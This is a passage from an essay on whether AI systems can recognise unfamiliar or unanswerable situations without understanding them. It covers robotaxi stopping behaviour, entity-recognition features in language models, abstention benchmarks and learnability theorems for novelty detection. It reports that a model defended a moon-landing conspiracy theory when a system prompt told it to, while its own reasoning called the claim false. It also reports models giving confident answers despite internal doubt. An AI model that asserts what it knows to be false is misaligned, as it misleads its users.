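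| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury in a crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury in a secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself. The crash data come from reports it must file with the government, and the human figures come from police records, which Waymo adjusts for the streets its cars use most. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts for the roughly one in three that nobody reports to the police. An independent comparison over about 50 million miles found a smaller but still large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

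Raw crash counts can give the opposite impression from crash rates. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell.

I think these figures show that a car doesn't need a full understanding of the road to be safer than a person. Nearly half of the avoided injury crashes are collisions between vehicles at intersections, which are among the most ordinary events in driving. A system reliably good at ordinary driving can have a far better record than people even if it handles strange situations worse than they do.

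The improvement is smaller for secondary crashes, a kind of strange situation in which one collision leads to another, as in San Francisco. Waymo had 19 secondary crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 30, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The smaller improvement may only mean that such crashes are hard for anyone to avoid.

Some dangers may be too rare to have shown up yet, so a low crash rate doesn't guarantee safety. If a particular kind of disaster has never happened in 271 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one per 90 million miles or so.

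### When stopping is the wrong response

The safety proposal treats stopping as the action that needs no understanding. The Cruise car pulled over to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision. Cruise's staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving.

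Koopman suspects that public anger contributed to this design. Cruise cars had repeatedly stalled and blocked traffic in San Francisco, sometimes in groups, so the company had a strong reason to get them out of the way quickly.

The opposite choice caused problems for Waymo's cars on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests spiked, answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening.

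Dark traffic lights are a familiar hazard, and a single car sending a request about one would have caused little trouble. The problem arose because one event led much of the fleet to send requests at the same time. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises that to 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are in the queue and the next one has to wait 30 minutes. Staffing for the average number of requests gives little protection against such a surge.

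The crash comparison counts only collisions in which something touches a Waymo car, so it leaves out all of these incidents, such as a car blocking a fire engine without being hit.

The reply that false alarms are tolerable holds only if stopping does little harm and someone is available to respond. During the power cut, neither condition was reliably met. Staying put would have been right for the Cruise car but was wrong for many of the Waymo cars, so a car needs some understanding of its situation even to judge whether staying put is safe. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

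## Language models and the names they recognise

A language model can stop by replying that it doesn't know, which usually causes much less trouble than stopping a car. But it needs some sign that it lacks the answer, and it isn't obvious how it could have one without already knowing the subject. For questions about people, films or places, models partly solve this with internal features that respond to whether a name is familiar.

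### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from a public database and asked the model for facts about each one. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

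They then recorded the model's activations at the last token of each name (a token is a word or part of a word). They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Oh and colleagues used on images, to rewrite these activations as a long list of features. Each feature's score was the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find a feature that worked for all four types of entity, Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's lowest score across the types and chose the feature for which this was highest. They repeated this with the subtraction reversed to find a feature for unknown names.

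The best features were in the middle layers. One responded to LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and to "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan". The last two examples are hand-picked, but they suggest the signal is fairly precise, since a crude measure of similarity would probably classify both as familiar. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown names were more active and those for known names were less active.

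To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the chat version of the smaller Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question, and strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly fewer than usual. These changes were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so the features may have less effect in normal use. More convincingly, when the researchers edited the model's weights so that no component could activate the "unknown" feature, the model declined far fewer questions. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

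The features also affect recall. When a model answers a question about a person, certain attention heads attend to the name and extract facts from it. They attend more to known names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduces this attention even when the name is famous.

The autoencoders learned from the base model, the version Google had not yet trained to chat or decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training repurposed an existing signal. If so, the model learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones largely as a by-product of learning to predict text, without separate training.

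### A refusal that recognition switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features like these interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a more readable copy of the model out of 30 million features and used it to map which features raised or lowered others on a given prompt. They then changed those features in the real model to see if its answers changed as the map predicted.

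One prompt was a question about which sport Michael Batkin plays. As a plain text predictor, the model continues a sentence about this unknown name with "pickleball", which is reasonable because such sentences usually end with a sport. As a chat assistant, it replies with an apology and an explanation that it has no record of him. According to the map, the apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features, which the chat format activates, apparently for every question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. Other features make naming a sport more likely, but their effect is too weak to change the reply.

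The name Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

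When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had activated several of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and these suppressed the refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

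An example with made-up numbers can illustrate the error. Suppose the "can't answer" signal starts at 10, recognition of the name subtracts from it, and the model declines if more than 5 is left. Batkin's name subtracts 0, so the model declines. Jordan's subtracts 10 and Karpathy's 6, so it answers the questions about both of them. The result doesn't depend on whether the model remembers a paper by Karpathy, so it is the same for a question about his field, which the model can answer, and for one about his papers, which it can't. This is another example of premise 2, because the name is familiar but the fact is unknown.

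The Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that the small Gemma model, when prompted in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that manipulating its recognition features works on this false answer too. Recognition therefore seems to signal familiarity, which is only loosely connected to being right.

The explanation of Claude's refusals is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to change features by much more than their normal range to affect the answers. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse, as it should have under the simplest version of the explanation.

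Models also have signals that depend on more than the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that a Gemma chat model had answered and found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Such a feature could in principle detect the Karpathy mistake. Its AUROC was 0.732, which means that if you pair a right answer with a wrong one at random, the feature is more active before the right one about a quarter of the time.

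### Doubt that is too weak to change the answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how often such doubt affects the reply. They took the scores a model gives to possible first tokens and compared the highest score among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance with the highest among all other tokens. If the second is higher, the model is leaning towards an answer. On one unanswerable question, the best answering token scored 3.25 higher, making it about 26 times as probable as the best declining one. The higher-scoring option matched the full reply in 97.6 per cent of cases.

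Across ten open models and three sets of questions, this difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.811. The models still leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for the best model to 41 per cent for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5 per cent. Components in earlier layers promoted answering, and those in later layers counteracted this, often too weakly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, seems to refuse by default. The questions differed as well as the models. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that have no known answer or are missing their supporting text. These can be full of familiar names, which might already have switched off a default refusal.

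They also trained a small classifier on the activations of these components to decide when the model should answer. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did, and the improvement carried over to question sets it had not been trained on. Li and colleagues' helpful directions for images didn't transfer this way. One possible reason is that "there is no answer here" is closer to a single concept than "this object is new", because new objects can differ from familiar ones in any direction.

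### Questions that a model should not answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this behaviour. It put more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets to 20 models. One question states that a dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without giving the dog's weight. Other questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on recent events or personal opinion, or leave the user's intention unclear. A model counts as abstaining if it says "I don't know" or points out what is wrong with the question. A language model judged the replies, with 88 per cent accuracy on a sample that people had labelled.

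The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100 per cent on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on one medical dataset. Even the best model struggled with questions that lacked context, relied on false premises or were subjective. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

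Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had focused on. The researchers made problems in these subjects unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but no better at abstaining and sometimes worse.

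The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent that a problem can't be solved but fail to decline it. In these cases the model has encoded the problem, but the encoding lacks relevance because the doubt doesn't affect the final answer.

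Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is responsible. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of success earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so a model trained this way should always guess. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above one half. If it loses 10 points, the chance has to be above about 91 per cent. The right cut-off depends on how much harm a mistake does, which the model's uncertainty doesn't measure.

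A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them much more likely to decline good questions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this teaches a model to reason about uncertainty. But the result suggests that some of the failures came from not acting on a signal the model already had, and that a designer can partly correct this with a few sentences telling the model when that signal matters.

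### Two kinds of false premise

Name recognition can catch false-premise questions that ask about something that doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about invented concepts. The models treated the concept as real 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what it meant, but only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed. So they often had the information to tell that a concept was invented, but used it only when asked about its existence. Gemma 3 failed on 73.3 per cent of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 7.3 per cent. However, the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, so some of the low failure rates reflect general caution.

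Training seems to determine how well a model uses the signal. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' devices with 110 questions that had false premises, such as the existence of an invented thing. The model gave a confident, made-up answer to 69.1 per cent of them, between 43 and 62 percentage points more than three other small models. It wrongly declined only 0.7 per cent of ordinary questions.

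Other questions name only real things but assume something false about them. "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" contains nothing unfamiliar, but Einstein won only one. Like traffic lights on a truck, the question puts familiar parts in a misleading relation. Recognising the names makes the model more likely to answer wrongly, because it switches off the refusal.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this kind of question on five small models, using 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the questions rested on a false assumption. All came from the same forum and period, so the models couldn't use style to separate the two halves, as models could in some earlier tests. The models answered both halves equally fluently.

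| What the researchers asked the model | AUROC for spotting a false premise |
|---|---|
| Whether it knows the answer, before answering | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Whether its answer is true, after answering | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Whether the question's premise is sound | 0.64 to 0.67 for four models, 0.43 for the fifth |

Even asking the models directly whether a question's premise was sound did little better than guessing. One model gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and questions with false premises 0.84, so it accepted nearly everything. Every signal read from the models' internal activations detected false premises better than their replies did. The activations therefore contained information about the false premises that was missing from the replies.

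Name recognition is some of the best evidence for the reply that measuring similarity is easier than understanding. A model can decline a question about Wilson Brown without knowing any facts about him, because failing to recognise his name triggers the refusal. Dietterich and Guyer proposed a similar explanation for how models detect new objects in photographs. But the signal is easy to compute only after a model has learned a great many names. For example, a model can detect the error in "20 Angry Men" only if it has learned the real title.

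Detecting false premises about familiar things seems to require more. Correcting the question about Einstein requires knowing how many Nobel Prizes he won, which is knowledge of the subject, even if it is only one fact. Declining to answer might require less. Failure to retrieve a date for a second prize could serve as a warning not to give a year, even if the model can't distinguish a prize that never existed from a date it has failed to recall. Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" feature may be a signal of this kind. As the Karpathy example shows, the warning often fails because a search that should find nothing can return something plausible, such as a famous paper in the right field.

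### How far newer models have narrowed the gap

The models in AbstentionBench are several generations old, and current ones are much better at declining factual questions they can't answer. The clearest record of this improvement comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13 (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). A year later, the highest score was 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger.

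The test also gives a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. The lowest rate in April 2026 was 17 per cent, for a version of Grok 4.20, according to Artificial Analysis. By the start of November it was 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate can be misleading, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Argon's net score was outside the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right.

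The results of two leading models depend heavily on how often they guess. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, and a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22 per cent wrong. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered roughly two thirds wrongly and left the rest unanswered. Carbon's published scores imply that it got about 59 per cent right and only 5 per cent wrong. When it answered, it was right about 93 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for Fable. Carbon is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, which is nearly always true where safety matters.

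Developers can move a model along this trade-off. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the strong results of OpenAI and xAI models mainly to accuracy. By June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 ranked first in accuracy and 15th in avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for nearly the same net score. OpenAI moved the other way with GPT-6 Astra, whose hallucination rate in the company's own testing fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

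Progress on false premises is harder to judge. Anthropic redesigned its test before the April 2026 system card, so the results can't be compared with earlier ones, and the September card has no separate test of false premises. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April card, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0 per cent of false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0 per cent and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7 per cent. The more capable models did better, as one would expect if the task requires knowledge of the subject, although the models also differed in training.

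The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 often defended a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, when instructed to in a system prompt. Lack of knowledge wasn't the obstacle, since the model identified the claim as false in its written reasoning. It complied partly because it judged the harm to be low.

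## What can be proved about agents that ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar

None of the detectors described so far comes with a guarantee, and Dietterich believed that none could, because nobody can guarantee a representation that separates the unknown from the known. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proves that an agent can act safely in an unknown environment if it asks for help at the right moments. The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, so whether it shows that an agent can detect novelty without understanding depends on how much understanding that measurement requires.

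### One attempt and a mentor

Most theory about learning by trial and error assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Plaut and colleagues show what goes wrong without that assumption, using a choice between two actions. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever. The agent can't tell which is which until it tries one, and then it can't go back, so without further assumptions no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

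Their solution is to give the agent a mentor. At every step the agent observes the current state and can ask the mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. The agent starts with no knowledge, never gets a second attempt and never observes its reward, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, because the agent only has to do about as well as the mentor.

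Regret here means the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and then act independently. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has nearly the maximum regret. Some earlier definitions compare the two only in the states that the agent reaches. Under those definitions, an agent in Hell counts as successful because every action there is equally bad.

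### Act if a similar case is close enough

At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action based on the mentor's earlier answers. Among the stored cases in which the mentor took that action, the agent finds the one nearest to the current state. If the distance is at most a threshold ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and stores the new case. It also asks at random on some steps so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

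A past case supports a proposed action only if the mentor took the same action in it. If a car proposes to drive on, a very similar case in which the mentor braked does not support that choice.

The guarantee depends on local generalization, the assumption that an action safe in one state is probably safe in a similar state. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the mentor's action there. For some fixed number *L* and any two states *s* and *s*′, the assumption is

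|μ(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *m*(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*s*, *s*′).

The left side is the change in safety when the agent is in *s* but uses the action the mentor chose in *s*′. If *L* is 2 and the states are 0.01 apart, using that action changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points.

The agent acts on its own only within ε of a relevant case, so no single mistake can add more than *L*ε to the risk. If the learning algorithm makes *M* mistakes, they add at most *L*ε*M* in total. Plaut and colleagues make ε smaller the longer the agent has to run, and show that this total then approaches zero. An average risk approaching zero would not be enough, because small risks add up over a long run.

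An agent that is safe in this sense also earns high reward. The agent never observes its reward or its chance of catastrophe, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The limit on added risk therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including "ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone". So the agent visits nearly the same states as the mentor, about as often, and collects nearly the same reward.

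The proof also requires the agent to know in advance a class of policies (rules that assign an action to every state) that includes the mentor's. This class must have a finite VC dimension, which means there is a largest number of states on which its policies can produce every possible combination of actions. The environment must also not concentrate too heavily on a few states, unless the class is limited more strictly.

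Under these assumptions, the regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions of the state. The exponent is always below 1, so as *T* grows, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps it spends asking approaches zero.

### Two spots on an X-ray

Whether local generalization holds depends on how situations are encoded. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the spots are otherwise alike, they probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so a doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other. But if the risk jumps for any spot over 3 mm, an encoding that treats size as a single number may violate local generalization.

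As a made-up example, suppose the doctor leaves 3 mm spots alone and biopsies anything larger. For a 3.1 mm spot, a biopsy avoids disaster with probability 0.99, and leaving it alone does so with probability 0.69. The difference is 0.30 and the distance from a 3 mm spot is 0.1, so *L* must be at least 3. With the same probabilities, a 3.001 mm spot requires an *L* of at least 300. The required *L* grows without bound as spots get closer to 3 mm, so no fixed *L* works.

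Plaut and colleagues answer that a more nuanced encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. For instance, it could include a second number that is 0 up to 3 mm and 1 above it. Two spots on opposite sides of the limit are then at least 1 apart, so an *L* of 0.3 is enough. But whoever adds that number has to know that the risk jumps at 3 mm, which is the kind of knowledge premise 4 is about.

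### What happens without the assumption

The agent needs local generalization. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* with an example in which each state is a random number between 0 and 1. They divide that range into many short sections. The agent must take an unusual action in one randomly chosen section and the usual action everywhere else. A single mistake is fatal, and the mentor never makes one.

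Suppose there are 30,000 sections and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. It has about a 97 per cent chance of never asking in the special section, although about 33 of its decisions fall there. If it takes the usual action wherever it hasn't asked, it fails in the special section, but if it tries the unusual action somewhere, it will almost certainly do so in the wrong section. For any algorithm, if the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero as the number of steps grows, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1.

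The mentor's policy in this example is very simple, so a simple policy is not enough to make the agent safe. Local generalization is not enough either. It holds in a second example from the same paper, but the right action there varies arbitrarily from section to section. With 30,000 sections and *L* equal to 1, a wrong guess adds on average only a 1 in 120,000 chance of catastrophe, but the agent guesses wrong about half the time, so its chance of surviving a million steps is about 2 per cent.

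An agent might avoid the limits set by these theorems in two ways. It could keep asking for help at a constant rate, which the theorems don't cover, and an agent that asks at every step is as safe as its mentor. It could also rely on some assumption other than local generalization. Plaut and colleagues mention Bayesian inference, in which the agent maintains probabilities for the different ways the world might work, although the calculations are often too large to carry out.

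### Does a distance require less than an encoding?

Plaut and colleagues answer the worry about encodings with a formal version of the reply that measuring similarity is easier than understanding. The agent needs only the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant case, which they argue is easier to obtain than a full encoding. It doesn't need access to the encoding or to know *L*. In the 2024 paper, they add that it is enough for some suitable encoding to exist, and that an ordinary novelty detector's score could serve as the distance.

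The agent needs far less information than an encoding contains. At each step, the algorithm only checks whether the distance exceeds ε, so one yes-or-no answer is enough. A detector could give that answer without being able to describe a tumour or predict how it will grow.

The answer still has to be correct, which under local generalization means that the distance between two states, multiplied by *L*, must be at least as large as the harm from borrowing an action. Boult and colleagues measured relevance in almost the same way as this harm, as the extra loss compared with the best available action. A distance that satisfies the assumption therefore contains a cautious estimate of relevance, though it needn't contain any predictions.

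In the toy example where the encoder drops the second coordinate, the distance between the known object and the new one is 0. An agent that used this distance would treat the new object exactly like the known one, and the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply to the agent.

Setting the distance between any two different states to 1 gives a trustworthy distance without any understanding. Local generalization then holds with *L* equal to 1, because a probability can't change by more than 1. But with any threshold below 1, the agent asks for help in every state it hasn't already asked about. Safety alone therefore doesn't require understanding, but safety with few questions requires a distance that is small between states whose differences don't matter.

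The mentor's answers could in principle show that the agent's distance measure is flawed. If the mentor acts differently in two states that seem identical to the agent, the encoding must be missing something. But the agent finds this out only if it asks, and in a state that seems familiar it asks only at random. If it asks at random on 3 per cent of steps, it has a 97 per cent chance of acting on its own the first time it meets a hidden danger.

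Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has to compute distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect novelty detector, which they call a major open problem. Their theorem shows what an agent could achieve if someone guaranteed the representation. Dietterich doubted that anyone could, so the theorem doesn't refute him.

### The number of questions

Even with a perfect distance measure, the agent may have to ask very often. The table gives the approximate number of questions in a million steps, ignoring constants. The learning algorithm uses the random questions to learn what the mentor does. A single question can count in both columns.

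| Dimensions | Random questions | Questions about unfamiliar states | Steps before the random questions fall to one step in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 530,000 | 280,000 | 10²² |
| 100 | 930,000 | 870,000 | 10²⁰² |

With one dimension, the agent asks for help on about 3 per cent of steps, and only a small fraction of the time because something is unfamiliar. With ten dimensions, it asks on more than half of steps. At a thousand decisions a second, 10²² steps would take about 300 billion years.

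The number rises so quickly because the agent needs a stored case near every state it might reach. With a threshold of 0.1, about 10 cases cover a line of length 1, about 100 cover a square with sides of that length, and about 10 billion cover the equivalent cube in ten dimensions.

Ignoring the constants makes the limit on questions about unfamiliar states look tighter than it is. If the states are spread over a region 2 units across instead of 1, the limit grows by a factor of 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for ten dimensions. It is then far above a million, so it guarantees nothing over a million steps. Similarly, with ten dimensions and everyday values for the constants, the limit on regret exceeds all the reward the agent could earn in that time.

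These are worst-case figures, and Plaut and colleagues describe their limits as "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions. They expect that an agent given a collection of past cases would need far fewer questions. An agent whose states cluster in a small part of the space should also do better. The theory is improving, since the 2024 paper's algorithm would have needed about 720,000 questions in ten dimensions.

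An agent with a poor encoding still misses some dangers, but one with a rich encoding of the thousand or so numbers that image encoders commonly produce asks for help on about 99 per cent of a million steps. The agent can be both safe and independent only if its encoding has few dimensions and they are the ones that matter. Reiss and colleagues found the same tension in detectors that add up many irrelevant numbers.

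### When a system can learn to detect novelty

The mentor theorems assume that the agent already has a working distance. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) expands a 2022 paper on when a system can learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector. The same algorithm must do this for every pairing of familiar and novel data in some permitted set.

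If the set includes every possible pairing of familiar and novel sources, detection is not learnable unless all the available detectors flag the same inputs. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either source. The best way to treat such an input depends on how common novel inputs are, which can't be learned from familiar examples.

Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable for a class of detectors with finite VC dimension, which would normally make learning possible. The result assumes that every input is flagged by at least one detector in the class, and that there is no limit to how many inputs a detector can accept as familiar.

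They also found that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detectors built from fully connected neural networks can learn to tell them apart exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, so a detector could in principle memorise all the familiar ones and flag the rest. But the number of possible 64-by-64 colour images has nearly 30,000 digits, so this doesn't help in practice.

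A more realistic result assumes that designers work with a finite number of familiar datasets. Detection is learnable exactly when, for each dataset, a single detector can perform close to the best possible on both the familiar data and every permitted kind of novelty. Learning therefore depends on restricting novelty to kinds that one detector can handle. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

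Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached somewhat more hopeful conclusions by relaxing the definition. They let the number of examples the algorithm needs depend on the data, so it need not be known in advance.

| Assumption about the data | Learnable in the weaker sense? | Learnable with a number of examples fixed in advance? |
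|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The same, and the familiar data have a density | Yes | No |

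The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a class of detectors simple enough for ordinary learning would also be learnable here if it always contains a perfect detector. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. If all the novel inputs are at that one number, no finite set of familiar examples reveals which number it is.

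When a gap of known size separates familiar inputs from novel ones, the successful algorithm accepts any input that is closer to a training example than the size of the gap, and flags everything else. It never accepts a novel input, and false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. The mentor theorem uses nearly the same rule. Both require somebody to know the size of the gap, and both require the gap to exist in the representation that the detector uses. There is no such gap if the encoder gives a dangerous object the same representation as a harmless one.

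Smooth densities are more encouraging because they allow detection even when novel inputs come arbitrarily close to familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may often have similarly helpful properties, which would explain why detectors work better in practice than the general theorems imply.

### Perfect knowledge of the familiar data

More training examples would not remove every limit on detecting novelty. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that any detector that scores inputs one at a time, even with perfect knowledge of the familiar data, does no better than chance against some kinds of novelty. Their only real assumption is that different inputs can get the same score.

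In one example, familiar points are scattered around a centre in two dimensions, and their density depends only on their distance from it. A novel source moves every point onto a diagonal line but keeps its distance from the centre. The density scores are distributed exactly as before, so the AUROC is 0.5, although the difference is obvious on a plot. A detector that measured each point's direction would catch this change but miss others.

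This is premise 2 applied to the last stage of a detector, where the score itself discards information. It is less worrying for safety than it sounds, because the familiar source could also have produced every point on the diagonal. The detector misses a change of source, but no single input is unusual. Zhang and colleagues also show that if novel inputs occur only where familiar ones never do, a perfect density model gives the novel inputs a density of zero and detects all of them.

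*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, by Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh, describes a different problem, which is that density depends on the encoding, even when the encoding loses no information. Suppose familiar values *x* lie between 0 and 1 and have a density of 2*x*. The density is 0.2 at *x* = 0.1 and 1.8 at *x* = 0.9, so a detector ranks 0.1 as more suspicious. Storing *x*⁴ instead still lets us recover *x*, but it squeezes the small values together. The density becomes 50 for the object at *x* = 0.1 and about 0.6 for the one at *x* = 0.9. The detector now ranks the second object as more suspicious, although the objects haven't changed.

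Le Lan and Dinh proved that re-encoding the data can give every point almost any density. They assume that the familiar data have a positive density throughout a convex region. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can also swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Premise 2 is about information that the encoder drops, but in these examples the encoder drops nothing. The detector fails because of how the information is arranged. Detectors that use distances have the same weakness. The values 0.1 and 0.2 are 0.1 apart, but only 0.0015 apart after the re-encoding, so an agent that asks for help when a distance exceeds a fixed threshold might ask in one encoding and not in the other.

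A detector can avoid the problem by dividing the familiar density by the density expected of novel data, because re-encoding multiplies both by the same factor. But someone has to guess in advance how the novel data are distributed.

Zhang and colleagues replied that no re-encoding can move a point from outside the familiar range into it, so novelties that lie entirely outside that range remain detectable. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real data are so cleanly separated, since even slight random noise in every pixel would make two sets of images overlap. Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption of separation is untestable. Guaranteeing perfect detection from density would also require a model that assigns exactly zero density to everything outside the familiar range, and current models spread some probability over all possible images.

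### Allowing for something one cannot describe

An agent that cannot describe a danger might still realise that its picture of the world is incomplete. Economists have tried to represent this formally. Their standard model lists every possible state of the world and treats an event as a set of these states. An agent knows an event if the event holds in every state the agent considers possible.

Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that standard models of this type rule out unawareness. They start from three reasonable requirements:

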